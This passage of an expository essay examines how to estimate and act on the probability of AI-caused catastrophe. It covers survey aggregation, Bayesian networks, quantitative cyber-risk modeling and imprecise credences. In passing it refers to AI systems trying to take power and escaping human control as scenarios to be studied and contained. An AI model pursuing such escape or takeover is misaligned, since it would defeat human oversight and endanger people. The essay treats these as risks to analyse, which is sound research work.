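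For the entry, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk answered a survey, 14 of whom considered themselves at least somewhat expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that people would build the AI and left out catastrophes that someone deliberately causes with AI. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each question, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting risk estimates were below 3%, while around one in 20 were 50% or more.

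Low results are common because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer can shrink the total a lot and no later answer can raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave the total at 1.3%.

The headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by multiplying the 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 risks was about 9.6%. The choice of average therefore determined whether the result was below the 3% that would have changed the foundation's mind.

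For a single choice that maximises expected value, the ordinary mean is the right one. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that the risk is 1% and gives a 10% chance to its being 50%. Here is what the different averages make of that:

| Summary of her uncertainty | Risk |
|---|---|
| Most likely value | 1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Ordinary mean | 5.9% |

If the programme costs 3 units, its threshold is 3%. There is a 90% chance that the risk is 1%, in which case she loses 2 units by acting, and a 10% chance that it is 50%, in which case she gains 47. On average she gains 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 47 = 2.9 units, the same as the formula gives for the ordinary mean risk of 5.9%. If she used the most likely value or the geometric mean, she would turn down a good programme, because both are below the threshold. The ordinary mean works because the expected loss is 1,000 times the average of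 the possible risks, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is, and that average is the ordinary mean.

The geometric mean is useful for combining forecasts from several people. Its supporters cite two large comparisons in which it did better than the alternatives, and treat it as a good default when forecasters are about equally well informed. One reader of the entry suggested a sensible compromise of using the geometric mean to combine different people's estimates for each question, and then the ordinary mean when deciding what to do about the remaining uncertainty.

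A more damaging objection is that the computer combined answers from different people. If an optimist gives each of six premises a 10% probability and a pessimist gives each 99%, their overall risk estimates are one in a million and 94%. Trusting them equally puts the risk at 47%. But if a computer picks each answer at random from one or the other, the average estimate is only 2.6%, because most combinations contain several of the optimist's answers. Picking answers this way would make sense if each forecaster were right about some premises and wrong about others for unrelated reasons, but it makes much less sense if one of them simply understands AI better.

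The entry also reports results without the mixing. Multiplying each person's own answers gave an ordinary mean of about 17%, nearly twice the mixed figure. The geometric mean was 2.3%, compared with 1.6% with mixing.

The wide spread of risks does matter to a funder who can learn more before she acts. In the example above, if she could find out whether the risk is 1% or 50%, she would act only at 50% and gain 4.7 units on average, so the information is worth 1.8 units. The entry recommends such research, particularly on whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power, because the answers to that question best separated the low risks from the high ones.

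### A Bayesian network with three variables

Carlsmith's premises form a single chain, but in many problems one fact affects several others. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

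Suppose a technology may or may not be hard to control. This affects both whether there is a serious incident in the next year and whether there is eventually a catastrophe, so one node has arrows to the other two. These are the tables:

| | Hard to control (10%) | Easy to control (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in the next year | 38% | 4% |
| Eventual catastrophe | 32% | 2% |

Before the year begins, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. This is too low to justify funding a programme with a threshold of 10%.

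Then there is a serious incident. The chance that the technology was hard to control and had an incident was 0.1 × 38% = 3.8%, and the chance that it was easy to control and had one was 0.9 × 4% = 3.6%. The incident therefore raises the probability that the technology is hard to control from 10% to 3.8/(3.8 + 3.6) = 51%. The probability of a catastrophe becomes 0.51 × 32% + 0.49 × 2%, or about 17.4%, and the funder should now pay for the programme.

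Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the diagram. A serious incident is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95 by 4 gives 20 to 95, which is a probability of 17.4%.

Now suppose the incident was minor. Such an incident has a 60% chance of happening in a year if the technology is hard to control and a 31% chance if it is easy. The likelihood ratio for a catastrophe is then only about 1.5, so the funder's probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to 7.3%, and she still shouldn't pay. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of at least 2.1 to raise her probability from 5% past 10%. She can work that out in advance, so she knows which kinds of news should make her reconsider.

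A second minor incident the following year, with the same chances, would raise the probability to 10.8%, just past the threshold. A second newspaper report of the *same* incident should not change the probability, because multiplying by 1.5 again would count the same evidence twice. A year with no serious incident is also evidence, and lowers the probability from 5% to 4%. Someone who raises her estimate after every accident but never lowers it after a quiet year will end up with too high an estimate.

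The arrows also show what an action would do. If someone faked a serious incident, the probability of a catastrophe would stay at 5%, because faking an incident doesn't make the technology harder to control. If better control methods cut the chance that the technology is hard to control from 10% to 5%, the probability of a catastrophe would fall to 3.5%.

The three-node network needs only five numbers, but larger ones can need many more, because each extra yes-or-no variable that points to a node doubles the length of that node's table. A node with ten such variables pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities. To fill these tables, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, suggest combining experts' estimates with whatever data there are. They treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary observations, with more for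 a more confident expert. Suppose an expert gives an attack a 20% chance of success, with a weight of ten observations, and six of the next ten real attacks succeed. The new estimate is (2 + 6)/20 = 40%. With a weight of 90, it would be only 24%.

A network can be useful before anyone has filled in its probability tables. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah laid out the disputed assumptions behind different worries about AI in a diagram. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), on which Aryeh Englander worked, set out to extend it into a much larger diagram of how AI could lead to catastrophe. The links run from questions such as how quickly AI will improve to the outcomes people fear. Two people who disagree about the risk can use the diagram to find the question they disagree on.

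### From capability tests to estimates of risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories that provide the most advanced models to estimate and model large-scale risks to society using "state of the art" methods. The code does not define that phrase, and there is no consensus on what it means, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws partly on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper compares two proposals, one that estimates the harm from particular scenarios and one that uses Bayesian networks to tell when a risk has become intolerable.

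The scenario method comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios that represent a wider range of dangers, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They have tested the approach mainly on cyberattacks, where the yearly damage from a scenario is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

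They first estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers use little or no AI. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each make two attempts a year. An attempt succeeds if the group gets into a network (20%), then reaches valuable data (50%), then avoids detection (50%), so 5% of attempts succeed, or 10 a year. If each success causes $1 million of damage, the total is $10 million a year.

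The modeller next estimates how much AI adds to the risk. Companies already give their models standard tests of hacking ability, but a score isn't a probability of harm. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts how an AI model with a given score would change each quantity in the formula. The experts make their estimates separately, discuss them, and revise them, giving a most likely value and a range each time. Suppose they conclude that an AI model with a certain score would raise the number of groups to 150 and double the chance of getting into a network to 40%. The yearly damage would then triple to $30 million. Once the experts have linked scores to the quantities, the modeller can estimate the effect of a new AI model from its score with much less work.

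Because each estimate has a range, a computer repeatedly draws a value from every range and counts how often the resulting damage exceeds some amount. We might then be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level. The formula also helps in choosing defences. In the example, a measure that brings the chance of getting into a network back down to 20% halves the damage, from $30 million to $15 million.

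In the network proposal, Jackson and colleagues start instead from the point at which a government or company should act, for example by pausing the release of a model. Their network includes defences as well as AI capabilities, and it estimates the probability that the risk has crossed that point. Their case study is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. The network can be updated with each new test result or attack, but they acknowledge that this helps only if someone keeps supplying the evidence and reviews the diagram as well as the numbers. They add that society must decide how much risk is intolerable, because statistics can't settle that question.

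Both proposals have acknowledged difficulties. Most current models assume that their quantities are independent, though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Ten quantities form 45 pairs that might be related, and trying to estimate all those relationships may add more uncertainty than it removes. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Nobody can list every scenario, so a total from the scenario method is likely to be a lower bound on the risk, which makes it unsuitable for showing that a system is safe.

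The largest problem in modeling existential risk is the shortage of events to check a model against, which the makers of early models of nuclear reactor accidents also faced. Murray and colleagues say that even for present-day harms, little data links damage to the use of AI. There is no agreed list of the steps by which an AI system would escape human control, like the one security specialists use to describe cyberattacks. A funder could use SaferAI's method to estimate the damage from ransomware, but to extend that to a probability of human extinction, she would have to add stages like the last two in Carlsmith's argument, which no existing test measures.

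The workshop's participants agreed that modellers should record the assumption behind each number, so that they know what to change when an assumption fails. They also advised modellers to update a model when something important happens, such as a new type of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates, and to expect to need several models. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank three defences in the same order. A funder who has to pick one of those defences may need only this ranking, but a regulator who has to decide whether a risk is above 10% needs the figures to be about right.

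## The view that explicit numbers mislead where data are missing

Forecasters can eventually compare their estimates of next year's ransomware damage with the actual damage, but they can't do this for human extinction. Some people conclude that putting a number on extinction risk only gives a guess false authority, though they differ in how far they take this objection. Yudkowsky objects to inventing numbers where intuition would do better. The machine learning researcher Vaden Masrani objects to any probability that has no measurements behind it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object mainly to governments acting on such probabilities. Ord and two colleagues distrust tiny probabilities, even carefully calculated ones.

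### When intuition does better than an invented number

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people may do worse by making up numbers than by using an ability they already have. He believes that the laws of probability govern all good reasoning about uncertainty, but people often can't do the calculations those laws require. For example, a baseball player who tried to work out a probability for every spot where the ball might land would probably drop it, and catching the ball matters more than having consistent probabilities.

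His rule is that "Numbers should come from numbers." A count of past failures is a good source for a probability, but a gut feeling that somebody has translated into "one in a thousand" is not, because the events people describe that way don't reliably happen one time in a thousand.

Yudkowsky's example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. A conference speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety analysis contained a mistake and, if it did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least 1 in a million. Yudkowsky would have accepted the reasoning without the figures, since the analysis might be wrong. He objects that the figures make shaky reasoning look authoritative and make people think another physics paper could settle the matter.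 He suspects the speaker would have chosen the same figures whatever physicists had published. He would rather debate a general rule, such as whether to ban every physics experiment that nobody can prove safe with absolute certainty, because people would then think about more of the consequences.

He admits that his judgements conflict. A lottery with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would worry him more than the collider does. Yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He leaves the conflict unresolved, because changing one judgement just to match the other wouldn't make either more accurate.

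A common reply is that numbers are worth using because they reveal such conflicts. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that hackers using AI will shut down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her first estimate. If she had called all three "unlikely", she would not have noticed the conflict. Yudkowsky grants that numbers can expose inconsistencies, though they may not show how to fix them.

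His baseball example also involves a skill that players learn by watching thousands of balls land, and nobody has had that kind of practice with extinctions. His advice therefore suits an engineer who has handled many seals and has a bad feeling about one of them better than it suits a government that has to decide what to do about AI.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out the collider argument in full in *Probing the Improbable*. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. But that figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound.

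Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or it happens and the argument is unsound. Both can't be true, so the probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

As with Carlsmith's premises, the probabilities of things that must all be true multiply, so

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

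P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If that figure were one in a trillion, the answer would hardly change, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

How much a possible flaw matters depends on what would happen if there was one. With the chance of a flaw still at one in a thousand, the total is:

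| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million |
| 1 in ten | 1 in 10,000 |

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also examine a safety calculation for an earlier American collider. The calculation had about 30 steps and put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

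The safety case for that collider turned out to have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the machine had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that people can only observe a planet that has survived. When two researchers corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier estimate. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

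This makes P(X | not A) the weakest part of the method, and Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest to estimate. Their formula is still a good defence against extreme confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the Geneva collider's safety spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. A listener could take that figure at face value only if they were almost equally sure that the physics contained no dangerous mistake.

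People can also overcorrect for overconfidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows little about volcanoes. Someone asks him for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he answers 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Even if Ed thought there was a 1% chance that this estimate was wrong, and a 1% chance of an eruption if it was wrong, the combined probability would be only about 1 in 6,000.

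Yudkowsky complains that no physics paper could remove the doubt about the collider. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If the first argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the second has one in a hundred, the chance that both are flawed is one in 100,000. If catastrophe would still have a one in a thousand chance when both are flawed, the total chance of catastrophe falls from one in a million to about one in 90 million. The safety analysis for the Geneva collider combined several arguments. Any black holes it made should evaporate, and if dangerous ones could exist, cosmic rays would already have made them and destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments that rely on the same theories are not fully independent, so the true reduction would be smaller.

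A small chance that an argument is flawed makes little difference when the risk it implies is moderately large. If an argument implies a 10% risk and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the total risk must be between 9.99% and 10.09%. But nobody should be 99.9% sure that an argument like Carlsmith's is sound. A funder who gives it only a 50% chance of being sound gets a total between 5% and 55%, depending on her estimate of the risk if the argument is unsound, which the formula doesn't provide.

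### Probabilities without measurements

Masrani, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, goes further than Yudkowsky and argues that probabilities are informative about the world only when they are based on a dataset. Someone who has counted how often tea burns her mouth can give the probability that it will burn her tomorrow, but without that count she would have to make a number up, and calling it a credence wouldn't make it any better. He also doubts that experts can help, and asks on what grounds forecasters ignore theologians who are experts on the end of the world.

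For the long-run future, Masrani borrows an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and people can't know today what they will discover tomorrow. Masrani thinks this also rules out probabilities, including Ord's 10% for unaligned AI, because they would have to cover discoveries that nobody can yet describe. He makes an exception for conditional predictions.

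People can sometimes predict the results of discoveries without predicting the discoveries themselves. A patent office, for example, can use past counts to forecast how many applications it will receive next year without knowing any of the inventions. But control of advanced AI may depend on a few discoveries unlike any before. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason for a wide range of uncertainty about AI, though it doesn't show that every probability is as good as any other. The exception for conditional predictions is also of limited use, because the probability of a catastrophe if governments pause AI development still depends on what researchers discover during the pause.

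Masrani also makes a forecast. He says the events that brought humanity closest to extinction came from conflicts between ideas, and he finds it reasonable to assume that the future will be similar. He therefore recommends strengthening institutions that settle such conflicts peacefully. This may be good advice, but a funder who spends money on these institutions instead of on vaccines has judged that this would do more good.

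Many people think rationality requires credences, or numerical degrees of belief, because of the Dutch book argument. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 90% sure that it won't. She should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.80 and is certain to get back only $1. Masrani replies in *The Credence Assumption* that this argument affects only people who attach a single number to every belief, and that no law of nature requires anyone to do so.

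He is right about that. Someone who would buy Karnofsky's $100 ticket only for less than $20, and sell it only for more than $80, has no single credence, and nobody can trap her this way. She still has a range, though, and needs some way to choose when different values in it favour different actions. Masrani would have her think of new options and expose them to as much criticism as possible, which may well produce a better list. But if two good options survive the criticism and she can afford only one, she still has to decide between them.

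Even plentiful data may be too far from the event that matters. Titotal's example is terrorism. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between how many people an attack killed and how rare it was. Extending that relationship to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this seriously, because the relationship holds over about three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over seven more. A very slight downward curve in the relationship could make the result a thousand times lower, while future weapons might make it much higher.

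When people have no data, their estimates can depend more on how the question is asked than on anything they know. Titotal cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be wrong by a large factor. Experts' answers may depend less on the wording than these answers from the public did. But the cheapest programme in the running example has a threshold of 1%, which lies between the two medians, so the way the question was asked would have determined whether to fund it.

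Errors like these do extra harm when funders rank dangers. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (Titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse, which is that the option that looks best in a set of noisy estimates has probably been overestimated. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate will be 10%, so a funder who picks the danger with the highest estimate will almost certainly believe it is ten times as likely as it really is.

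### What governments may base a policy on

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI, because a government that restricts what people may do has to give reasons that those people could accept. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think that all three fail for extinction from AI. They don't object in principle to probabilities for one-time events, and they think forecasts of extinction from AI are acceptable as research and may even help companies.

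An inductive estimate is based on a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI risk, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

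In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander shows how arbitrary the choice of comparison can be when estimating the risk that AI kills humanity. He says that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also says that about a dozen human ancestors were wiped out and replaced by more intelligent successors, which suggests a risk near 100%.

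A deductive estimate uses a reliable model of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk this way. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to work out how often a large one should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are future technology and how governments respond to it, and there is no comparable theory of either.

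That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, high estimates of extinction risk from AI experts were at least a hundred times the low ones from skilled forecasters. A good record at predicting elections may not be a reason to trust a forecaster on extinction, because the skill may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring rules hardly penalise people who overestimate rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two predict different sets of events, and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, telling them apart with confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and a trillion with another.

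Those figures are so large because very few of the events in the example are rare. A test that used only rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million, she should expect about ten of them to happen. Almost certainly none would. In practice, it would be hard to find a thousand such events that resemble a catastrophe from AI.

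Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. There are reasons why estimates might be too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave these aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions.

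Narayanan and Kapoor also think that officials turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists. But the 15% was useful, because without it nobody would have known how much Khan's idea of optimism differed from theirs.

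### Replies from people who use forecasts

Alexander replies to this kind of scepticism in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about elections, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Most technologies don't destroy the world, so the estimate should start low, but AI seems more likely to do so than a trivial invention. Anyone who weighs such considerations ends up somewhere between impossible and certain, and can use a percentage to tell other people where. This is a good defence of stating a credence, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's question about when a government may use one person's credence to restrict somebody else.

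Other defenders of forecasting point out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast. They think policymakers can learn more from the warning signs that forecasters identify, and from who has been right so far about the pace of AI progress, than from the final percentage. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's blog adds that if many national security experts put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon within a year at 5%, no sensible government would ignore them on the grounds that the figure was unscientific.

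Englander objects more directly in a comment on AI Snake Oil, where the essay appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Englander asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. He is happy to support policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but wants them to do good if the risk is high too. He doesn't claim that uncertainty favours restrictions. Alexander calls the move from "nobody knows" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, the lack of data on what such ships do would not be a reason to relax.

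Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued against restrictions on grounds that don't depend on the size of the risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that limiting access to the most capable models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind. They would put the effort into resilience, such as protecting hospitals from hackers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. If they are right about how little time the restriction would gain, that counts against it even at a P(doom) of 50%. But the gain of a few months is also an estimate, and those months could be valuable if defenders used them well.

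### What the sceptics share with the rough-probability view

The sceptics and those who think a rough probability is usually enough agree that arguing over whether P(doom) is 10% or 12% is pointless, and both prefer to start with the available policies. But a funder who relies on a rough probability must be able to say that the risk is at least at her threshold. The programme that costs 1 unit is worth paying for at any risk above 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can justify choosing 1% over 0.01%. At 0.01%, the programme would save only a hundredth of a unit.

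Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Price about who bears the burden of proof. Price puts it on anyone who dismisses the danger, while they put it on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. These positions are compatible as long as Price is asking for research and attention and Narayanan and Kapoor are resisting licences and bans, but they conflict when a restriction is the only measure that would work.

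In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and rules requiring companies to report harmful incidents. This is a strict test, because a policy has to be worth its cost even if the risk is close to zero. Suppose a programme costs 20 units, removes a tenth of the risk as in the running example, and also brings 15 units of everyday benefits. It fails the test because the everyday benefits alone don't cover its cost, but it is worth its cost if the risk is above 5%, and at 50% it would bring a net gain of 45 units.

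Some decisions have no option that passes the test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that letting companies release powerful models for anyone to download would help people defend against ordinary misuse, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Banning such releases would have the opposite effects. They recommend that governments cautiously encourage open releases and be ready to change course. This makes sense only if uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, or if there will be enough warning to reverse the policy in time.

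## The view that one should keep a range and choose robustly

Narayanan and Kapoor's test favours policies that are useful whether the risk is large or negligible. A more general approach is to keep every probability the evidence allows and choose an option that does acceptably across all of them. People who take this approach agree with the sceptics that nobody can justify choosing 10% over 20% for the risk from AI, but they still calculate with the whole range instead of one figure.

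### Why thin evidence might call for a range

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and getting the answer 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, because nobody has evidence that supports eight digits. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) gives a harder case. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An onlooker has no statistics for judging how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and any exact answer seems arbitrary.

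Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce think that evidence like this warrants an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities with none singled out as correct. For the toothpaste, the set might run from 10% to 80%. They think a cleverer onlooker couldn't narrow that range, because the evidence doesn't support a narrower one. Someone with a rough credence may have an exact credence that he hasn't managed to find, but on Levi's view, someone with an imprecise credence may have no exact one to find.

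A single credence of 50% in heads doesn't show how much its holder knows about the coin. A set of credences can, and Joyce thinks this information is worth representing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the credence is exactly 50% for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, but covers the whole range from 0% to 100% for a coin that nobody has tossed. Defenders of single credences reply that the difference in knowledge shows up later, because the next toss should hardly change the credence for the tested coin but should change the credence for the untested coin a lot. That is true, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer betting on the tested coin now, as many people do.

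The economist Daniel Ellsberg found a similar preference that no single set of odds can explain. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that red is more likely than blue, and the second suggests the reverse. Some philosophers consider this a reasonable dislike of unknown odds. Others think people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

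A person with an imprecise credence learns by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in the set. If the set runs from 5% to 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves it to between 17% and 80%. But if it runs from 0% to 100%, no such evidence will narrow it, because 0% and 100% don't change and the updated values between them still cover the whole range. Walley accepts this as a consequence of claiming to know nothing, and points out that people who start with a slightly narrower set can learn normally.

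### Three rules for a divided set

Suppose the funder in the running example has a set of probabilities from 5% to 50%. If the programme costs 1 unit, every probability in the set favours acting. A rough credence is enough exactly when all the probabilities in the set favour the same choice. If the programme costs 20 units, she has an expected loss of 15 units at 5% and an expected gain of 30 at 50%, so she needs a further rule to decide.

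Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, though he lets a person's values narrow the choice further. The programme is best above 20% and doing nothing is best below it, so the rule permits both. Walley favours a more permissive rule, now called maximality, which also permits both because it excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability in the set.

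A third rule compares the worst expected result of each option and picks the least bad. Both options do worst at 50%, where the expected loss is 500 units without the programme and 450 + 20 = 470 with it, so the funder should pay. She should pay any price below 50, just as if she were certain that the risk was 50%. Mogensen (2019) objects in *Maximal cluelessness* that rationality surely doesn't require such pessimism, even if it permits it. The rule is also easy to misapply by looking only at what the funder gains or loses compared with doing nothing, which leaves out the catastrophe itself. Her worst result from acting would then be a loss of 15, and she would refuse.

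Levi's rule and maximality can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose a smaller programme costs 10 units and removes 4% of the risk, for a net gain of 40p − 10. Levi's rule excludes it because it is never the best option: the full programme is better above 20% and doing nothing is better below. Maximality permits it because it beats doing nothing above 25% and beats the full programme below about 17%. Permitting it looks like a mistake, since tossing a coin between doing nothing and the full programme would gain 50p − 10 on average, which is more than the smaller programme gains at every probability in the set. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Thornley won an essay competition with an argument that people with imprecise credences can use this fact to rule out some options.

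Being undecided between two options is different from finding them equally good. If the funder were sure that the risk was 20%, she would be indifferent at a price of 20 and would accept at 19. If she instead holds a set of probabilities from 5% to 50%, she is undecided at 20 and remains undecided at 19.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that no acceptable rule exists and that a perfectly rational person would therefore have exact credences. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

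| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Anyone who takes both bets A and B is certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Someone with a single credence never refuses both, because bet A is worth taking if her credence is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But if her credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Levi's rule and maximality then let her refuse each bet as it is offered, so she may end up with nothing.

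One proposal is to require her to bet as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of the set. Elga objects that if the evidence can't support an exact credence, it can't support an exact price for a bet either. Another proposal is that refusing bet A commits her to taking bet B. But she cares only about money, and once she has refused bet A, her choice about bet B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered her bet A, so Elga sees no reason why the refusal should matter.

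Some critics reply that the worst-case rule gives the right answer to anyone who thinks ahead. She can see that if she takes bet A, she will then take bet B to protect herself and gain $5, whereas if she refuses bet A, she will refuse bet B too and gain nothing. So she takes bet A. Elga has accepted that this works. But the rule has other faults. For example, it can require people to pay to avoid free information.

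Bradley and Steele (2014) argue instead in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They think a rule may permit someone to refuse both bets, as long as it doesn't require her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a problem with how someone chooses would not show that her *belief* was faulty.

In practice, a funder can usually avoid the trap by considering her options together. Maximality excludes refusing both bets, because taking both is $5 better under every probability. Elga's example is therefore a good reason to choose a portfolio of grants instead of judging applications one at a time, but a weaker reason to invent an exact credence.

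### When an action might do harm

Suppose now that the programme could raise the risk as well as lower it, with effects ranging from cutting it by a tenth to increasing it by a twentieth. Net of its cost of 1 unit, the funder could gain up to 4 or lose up to 3.5 if the risk is 5%, and gain up to 49 or lose up to 26 if it is 50%. Even an exact P(doom) wouldn't settle whether to pay, and a higher one would increase both the possible gain and the possible loss.

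Hilary Greaves argues that people who try to do good often face this problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. They have systematic reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She distinguishes this from the chance that an act has a freak result. Somebody who pulls a drowning child out of a river might be saving a future dictator, but might just as easily be saving someone who will stop one, and she thinks such possibilities cancel out.

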